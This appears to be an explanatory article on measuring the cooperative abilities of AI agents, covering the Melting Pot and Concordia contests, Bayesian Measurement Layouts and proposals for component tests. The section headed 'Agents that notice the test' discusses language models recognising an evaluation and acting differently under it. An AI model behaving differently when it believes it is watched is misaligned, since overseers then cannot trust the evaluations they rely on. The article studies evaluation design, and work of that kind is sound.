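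| Convention following | Adopt norms that emerge during play | Reality Show |
| Coordination | Align its choices with those of others | Pub Coordination |
| Hidden information | Decide without knowing what others know | Pub Coordination |
| Social networks | Deal with relationships that shape how others behave | Pub Coordination |

The meaning of a profile depends on which definition is used. An agent that talks its partner into a bad deal is a good negotiator under the first definition. The second includes the agent's intent, which a score doesn't show.

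For the 2023 contest, Trivedi and colleagues labelled the 51 final scenarios with 16 demands, including reciprocity, forgiveness and whether the focal agents were visitors.

### From scores to abilities

A *Measurement Layout* is a statistical model that estimates abilities from scores and labels. It is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each ability and narrows that range as scores come in. It is also hierarchical, connecting hidden abilities to visible scores through intermediate steps.

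The version in *Beyond the high score*, the re-analysis of the 2023 contest, has two kinds of hidden quantity. Each ability θ is a number between 0 and 1, and at the start every value is equally plausible. The *base chance* ρ is also between 0 and 1, and it stands in for an ability wherever a scenario does not demand that ability. The researchers expected it to be high. For every label j, the model calculates a local performance

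λⱼ = (1 − δⱼ)ρ + δⱼθⱼ,

where δⱼ is 1 if the scenario has the label and 0 if it does not. It then multiplies the local performances together to get the expected score, and allows the actual scores to vary around it. Because of the multiplication, an agent cannot make up for a missing ability by being very good at something else.

Suppose there are only two labels, persuasion and negotiation, and four scenarios that cover every combination of them. Two invented agents score as follows:

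| Scenario | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither label | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Persuasion only | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Negotiation only | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.595 | 0.595 |

Agents A and B have the same average score, but we can work out different ability profiles from their scores in each scenario. In the first scenario, both factors are the base chance, so ρ² = 0.81 and ρ = 0.9. Agent A's score in the second scenario is its persuasion ability times the base chance, so its persuasion ability is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. The third scenario gives 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8 for negotiation. These values match agent A's score in the fourth scenario, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. For agent B, the same steps give 0.8 for persuasion and 0.5 for negotiation.

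Real scores contain chance errors. If agent A had scored 0.50 in the fourth scenario, no pair of abilities would fit all four scores, and the model would produce compromise estimates with a wider range around each.

The method needs all these combinations. If the two labels always occurred together, only the first and last scenarios would exist. We would know that the two abilities multiply to 0.40, but we could not tell agent A from agent B.

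### Profiles of the Melting Pot entries

Chance errors and labels that occur together were both problems in the re-analysis of the 2023 contest. Its five authors had all worked on the contest report too. They used the scores of 26 entries, averaged over blocks of five episodes, which gave 16 scores per scenario for most entries and four for the eight weaker entries that had played only 20 episodes. They fitted a separate Layout to each entry, using four-fifths of its scores to estimate the abilities and the rest to check the predictions.

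Before fitting the model, the researchers had to discard more than half of the labels. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism applied to the same scenarios, so they kept only time pressure. Teaching and sanctioning also coincided. Of the 13 remaining labels, they kept the seven that were associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. They dropped defence and flexibility, among others. Trivedi and colleagues had earlier reported that the top-scoring entry was very good at both, but agents in general did not score lower in scenarios that the organisers thought required them.

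Higher-scoring entries had higher estimates for some abilities, but some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity, convention following and dealing with prosocial newcomers. The three submissions from the top-scoring team had reciprocity estimates of 0.41 to 0.42, while most other entries were above 0.5. This is consistent with the winner's agents usually defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

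The top entries' advantage showed up mainly in the base chance, which was 0.84 for the best entry and 0.74 for one from a low-ranked team. In a scenario with none of the seven labels, the expected score is the base chance raised to the seventh power, or about 0.29 for the best entry and 0.13 for the other (using the unrounded estimates). The best entry could therefore expect more than twice the other's score in such scenarios.

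The researchers conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their edge in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. This is plausible, since the winning team wrote its rules by hand for each substrate. But the base chance also reflects ordinary competence, such as finding the shortest way to an apple, so competent agents would do better in unlabelled scenarios even if their designers had never looked for loopholes. The low reciprocity estimates are better evidence that the top team did not succeed by cooperating, because competence alone should have raised those too.

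### How far to trust the estimates

Some estimates are much more precise than others. For the best entry, the model's 94% range is 0.38 to 0.45 for reciprocity but 0.61 to 0.93 for teaching. Some labels applied to only a few scenarios, and the researchers think this may be why teaching, forgiveness and time pressure did not separate the entries. They recommend labels that overlap less and apply to more scenarios.

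A second check is whether the profiles predict scores that were not used to fit the model. The Layouts predicted these scores better than an entry's average score did, except for a couple of the weakest entries. They explained little of the variation in scores for several others, and the researchers interpreted only profiles that explained more than a quarter of it. XGBoost and tabPFN, two machine-learning methods that don't estimate abilities, predicted slightly better than the Layouts.

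This test was fairly easy to pass. The researchers split the data by blocks of episodes, not by whole scenarios, so the fitting data almost certainly included other episodes of the scenarios used for testing. They used 653 of 816 blocks for fitting, and 653 is not a multiple of the 16 blocks in a scenario. The models used only the labels, but a rare combination of labels can identify a scenario almost as well as its name. A profile is useful to a contest if it predicts scores in a *new* scenario with familiar demands. Testing that would require holding back entire scenarios.

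The study also did not model how an agent's abilities vary between substrates. An agent may show reciprocity in Clean Up and none in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a single reciprocity score would then not accurately describe its behavior in either. The researchers did not have enough data to model this variation and suggest it for future work.

### Profiles in the Concordia Contest

Smith and colleagues first estimated how much each label changed the average agent's score. Most labels lowered it. Persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered it by 10 to 20 percentage points, which is a lot when the average score was only 0.426. They take these drops as a sign that the contest tested the abilities it was meant to test.

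They then fitted Measurement Layouts, again keeping only labels that were associated with lower scores, but this time adding the substrates and the mode as demands. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their higher persuasion ability. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These profiles cover only agents for which the Layout explained at least 35% of the variation in held-out scores. For some of the others, every model predicted scores less accurately than guessing the average.

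The Layout predicted about as well as linear regression, which adds up an effect for each label, and XGBoost predicted better than both. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so it can pick up patterns such as a label that matters only in visitor mode. Its better predictions suggest that the Layout's rule of multiplying abilities does not capture how demands combine in these scenarios. The Layout's advantage is that it produces a profile people can read, but that profile may mislead them if the rule is wrong.

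The labels pose a more serious problem. Smith and colleagues describe attaching them to substrates, and there were five substrates and eight labels. If every scenario has the labels of its substrate, the persuasion label applies everywhere except in Haggling. A low persuasion estimate then means only that an agent does worse outside Haggling than in it, for whatever reason. Likewise, the labels for coordination, hidden information and social networks all apply only to Pub Coordination, so no analysis can separate their effects. Scores from five substrates can determine at most four label effects besides the overall average, and the rest depend on the model's starting assumptions.

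Organisers can avoid this by varying the labels within a substrate. In one version of Haggling, for example, a merchant might have to persuade a doubtful business partner before selling. Comparing this with the ordinary version would show the effect of requiring persuasion.

### A missing ability or a harder scenario?

Even with perfect labels, a low score on labelled scenarios could mean either that the agents lack the ability or that the scenarios are harder for everyone, including agents that have it.

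In the earlier example of the well, a villager whose neighbour always refuses to help can score at most 0.4 on the rescaled range. Suppose the organisers label such a scenario "discouraging antisocial behaviour", and the base chance is 0.9, as in the example with two labels. A perfect agent scores 0.4, and the Layout estimates its ability at 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. The agent would appear to be bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour, even though no agent could have scored higher.

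The drops of 10 to 20 points are therefore weak evidence about what language models cannot do. Partners designed to be stubborn would also produce them, and so would long conversations, which a small model loses track of.

Comparisons between agents are better evidence. If another agent scores 0.25 in the same scenario, its estimate is 0.28, so the perfect agent's 0.44 still shows that the perfect agent handles the situation better. The gap in persuasion between the top agents and the baseline is therefore more informative than the average drop, although its meaning still depends on what the label stands for.

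Organisers could also measure a scenario's difficulty without relying on the entries. They could have people play it, or train an agent on the scenario itself, as Melting Pot did with its exploiters, to see what score is achievable. If the best available player gets 0.4, the scenario should count as difficult, and an agent that also gets 0.4 should not lose marks for it.

Matched pairs of tests, which differ in only one respect, would help too. For example, two versions of Pub Coordination could have the same friends and preferences, but in the first everybody hears that a pub has closed, and in the second only one person does. If an agent does well in the first version and badly in the second, the cause is probably the way it shares or looks for information.

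### The case for testing abilities separately

Another approach, which matched pairs already come close to, is to test one ability at a time instead of running a full scenario. The most notable argument for it comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which sponsored and co-organised both contests. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli, the foundation's associate director for research and grants, argues that agent evaluations should no longer be based on simulated cooperation problems. Two organisers of the Concordia Contest, Chandler Smith and Lewis Hammond, commented on the essay before publication.

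Tilli first objects that simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma are easy to score but reveal little about behaviour in more complicated situations. Complex scenarios are closer to real life, but they make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. She cites Hua and colleagues (2024), who studied language models in negotiation games.

Tilli also points out that language models react strongly to how a situation is described, which limits what such experiments can show. She cites Lorè and Heydari (2023), who compared the effects of a game's structure with those of its framing. Another problem is that models have probably read about the classic games in training and may repeat a familiar answer.

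Her third objection is that an agent that is not very good at pursuing goals may cooperate only because it failed to notice that it could gain by defecting. Observers could find this cooperation reassuring, and then a more capable agent would behave differently.

Using hidden scenarios addresses some of these problems. Concordia varied the places and times of its scenarios, so an agent that relied on one description would have lost points in others. Agents that cooperate indiscriminately also do badly if the organisers include partners who exploit them. But realistic scenarios are still harder to interpret, as the difficulties with Concordia's labels show. Its conversations about strikes and alliances were realistic, but the organisers could not easily say afterwards which ability had produced a score.

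### What a component test would measure

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes two kinds of work, measuring the extent to which an agent has a given property and measuring how that property affects the outcome when agents interact. It lists 27 properties in five groups, and the list grew out of a 2025 workshop of academic and industry experts.

| Group | Examples of questions |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Does the agent accept a cost to help others? Does it prefer to end up ahead of them? |
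| Modelling itself and others | Can it predict how another agent will respond? Can it judge who deserves trust? |
| Communication and commitments | Does it keep promises that have become costly? Can it deceive, persuade or threaten? |
| Norms | Does it recognise and follow the rules of a group? Does it sanction those who break them? |
| Strategy | Does it look for agreements that leave everyone better off? How easily can others exploit it? |

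Many of the questions mix *capabilities* (what an agent can do) with *propensities* (what it tends to do). An agent may be able to deceive but rarely do so, and contest scores do not separate the two. The list also does not divide properties into good and bad. Persuasiveness, which distinguished the best Concordia agents from the baseline, helps both a worker organising a strike and a swindler selling rotten apples.

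To test whether an agent keeps its promises, a researcher might have it agree to sell a neighbour ten apples for 12 coins, and then have somebody else offer 15. The researcher repeats this with hundreds of goods, prices and wordings of the offer, and records how often the agent keeps its word as the temptation grows. Varying the wording removes much of the influence of framing. The researcher also asks the agent separately what it promised, because an agent that remembers the promise and breaks it has a different fault from one that has forgotten. A contest score would treat both alike.

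For the first kind of work, Tilli cites a set of questions by Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) that tests how language models reason about decision theory. For the second, she cites Piatti and colleagues (2024), who found that agents used shared resources more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody behaved as they did.

The second example somewhat weakens her case, because Piatti and colleagues got their result by simulating a group of agents with a shared resource. She criticises this kind of experiment and lists their study among the existing simulations. Researchers can measure a property in isolation, but they have to let agents interact to learn whether it matters.

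### Agents that notice the test

Tilli's last objection is that a model may realise that it is being evaluated and behave differently. She cites five papers on this risk from 2024 and 2025, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by Needham and colleagues. She thinks the risk is greatest in simulations that look nothing like the work language models currently do. In State Formation, the model plays a village elder who has to fend off raiders. Nobody employs language models to do this, so a capable model could easily guess that the simulation is a test.

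Keeping scenarios secret stops entrants from preparing for their details, but it does not solve this problem, because an agent can recognise the kind of situation without having seen that particular scenario. Some entrants even told the model what kind of situation it was in. According to the report by Smith and colleagues, Secret AIgent gave its model game-theoretic context in the prompt, and the Omniscient Narrative Agent had its model treat each scenario as a story, from the narrator's point of view.

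Whether this matters depends on how the results are used. A contest that only ranks scaffolds can tolerate it, since all the entries face the same artificial setting and their designers want them to win. It becomes a problem when somebody uses the scores to predict how agents will behave with real money or real people. A model that recognises a test might cooperate more than usual because it has learned that evaluators like cooperation. It might also cooperate less because it treats the test as a game in which the aim is to win and nobody gets hurt. We could not detect either effect from the score alone, and we cannot assume that the two cancel out.

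Organisers could estimate the size of the effect by running each agent twice in the same scenario, once as usual and once with a sentence stating that the scenario is a simulation. If the behaviour changes a lot, the scores are a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. If it does not change, either the sentence makes no difference or the agent had already worked out that it was in a simulation, so the test can detect a problem but not rule one out. More ordinary settings would also help, since two purchasing agents settling a delivery date by email are closer to real work than merchants in Fruitville.

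Component tests have some advantage here because a short task, such as answering a supplier's message, is easier to disguise, though Tilli claims this only for some cases. An agent that saw hundreds of variations on one broken promise together might become suspicious, so researchers would have to give each task to a fresh copy of the agent that hasn't seen the others.

### How abilities combine

The best reply on behalf of contests is that agents need several abilities at once, and separate tests may not show how those abilities work together. An elder in State Formation, for example, has to negotiate with another village, persuade her own to accept the agreement, and then enforce it. The more she concedes to the other village, the harder it becomes to persuade her own, so an agent that is excellent at reaching agreements may reach ones that its village won't accept. Suppose that an agent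 passes a separate test of each ability 90% of the time. If the steps were independent, it would succeed at all three in 0.9³, or about 73%, of cases, but because they are not, its success rate could be far lower.

The foundation acknowledges that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another, which makes properties harder to test. It also acknowledges that many of the properties on its list overlap. For example, trustworthiness may depend on consistency, and how easily others can exploit an agent may depend on what it assumes about strangers. Tilli also asks whether an analysis would become obsolete if researchers had defined an important property badly or left it out. A contest is less exposed to this risk, because an ability that nobody listed still affects the score.

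For these reasons, the Cooperative AI Foundation does not want to abandon simulations. Tilli suggests using them to check predictions. Researchers would measure the properties separately, predict how a group of agents with those properties will behave, then run the scenario. A contest could do this with little extra work by giving every entry a set of component tests before the final. If researchers predict from the tests that an agent will succeed in 73% of State Formation scenarios and it succeeds in 45%, the difference suggests that the tests missed something, which researchers could look for in the transcripts of the failed negotiations.
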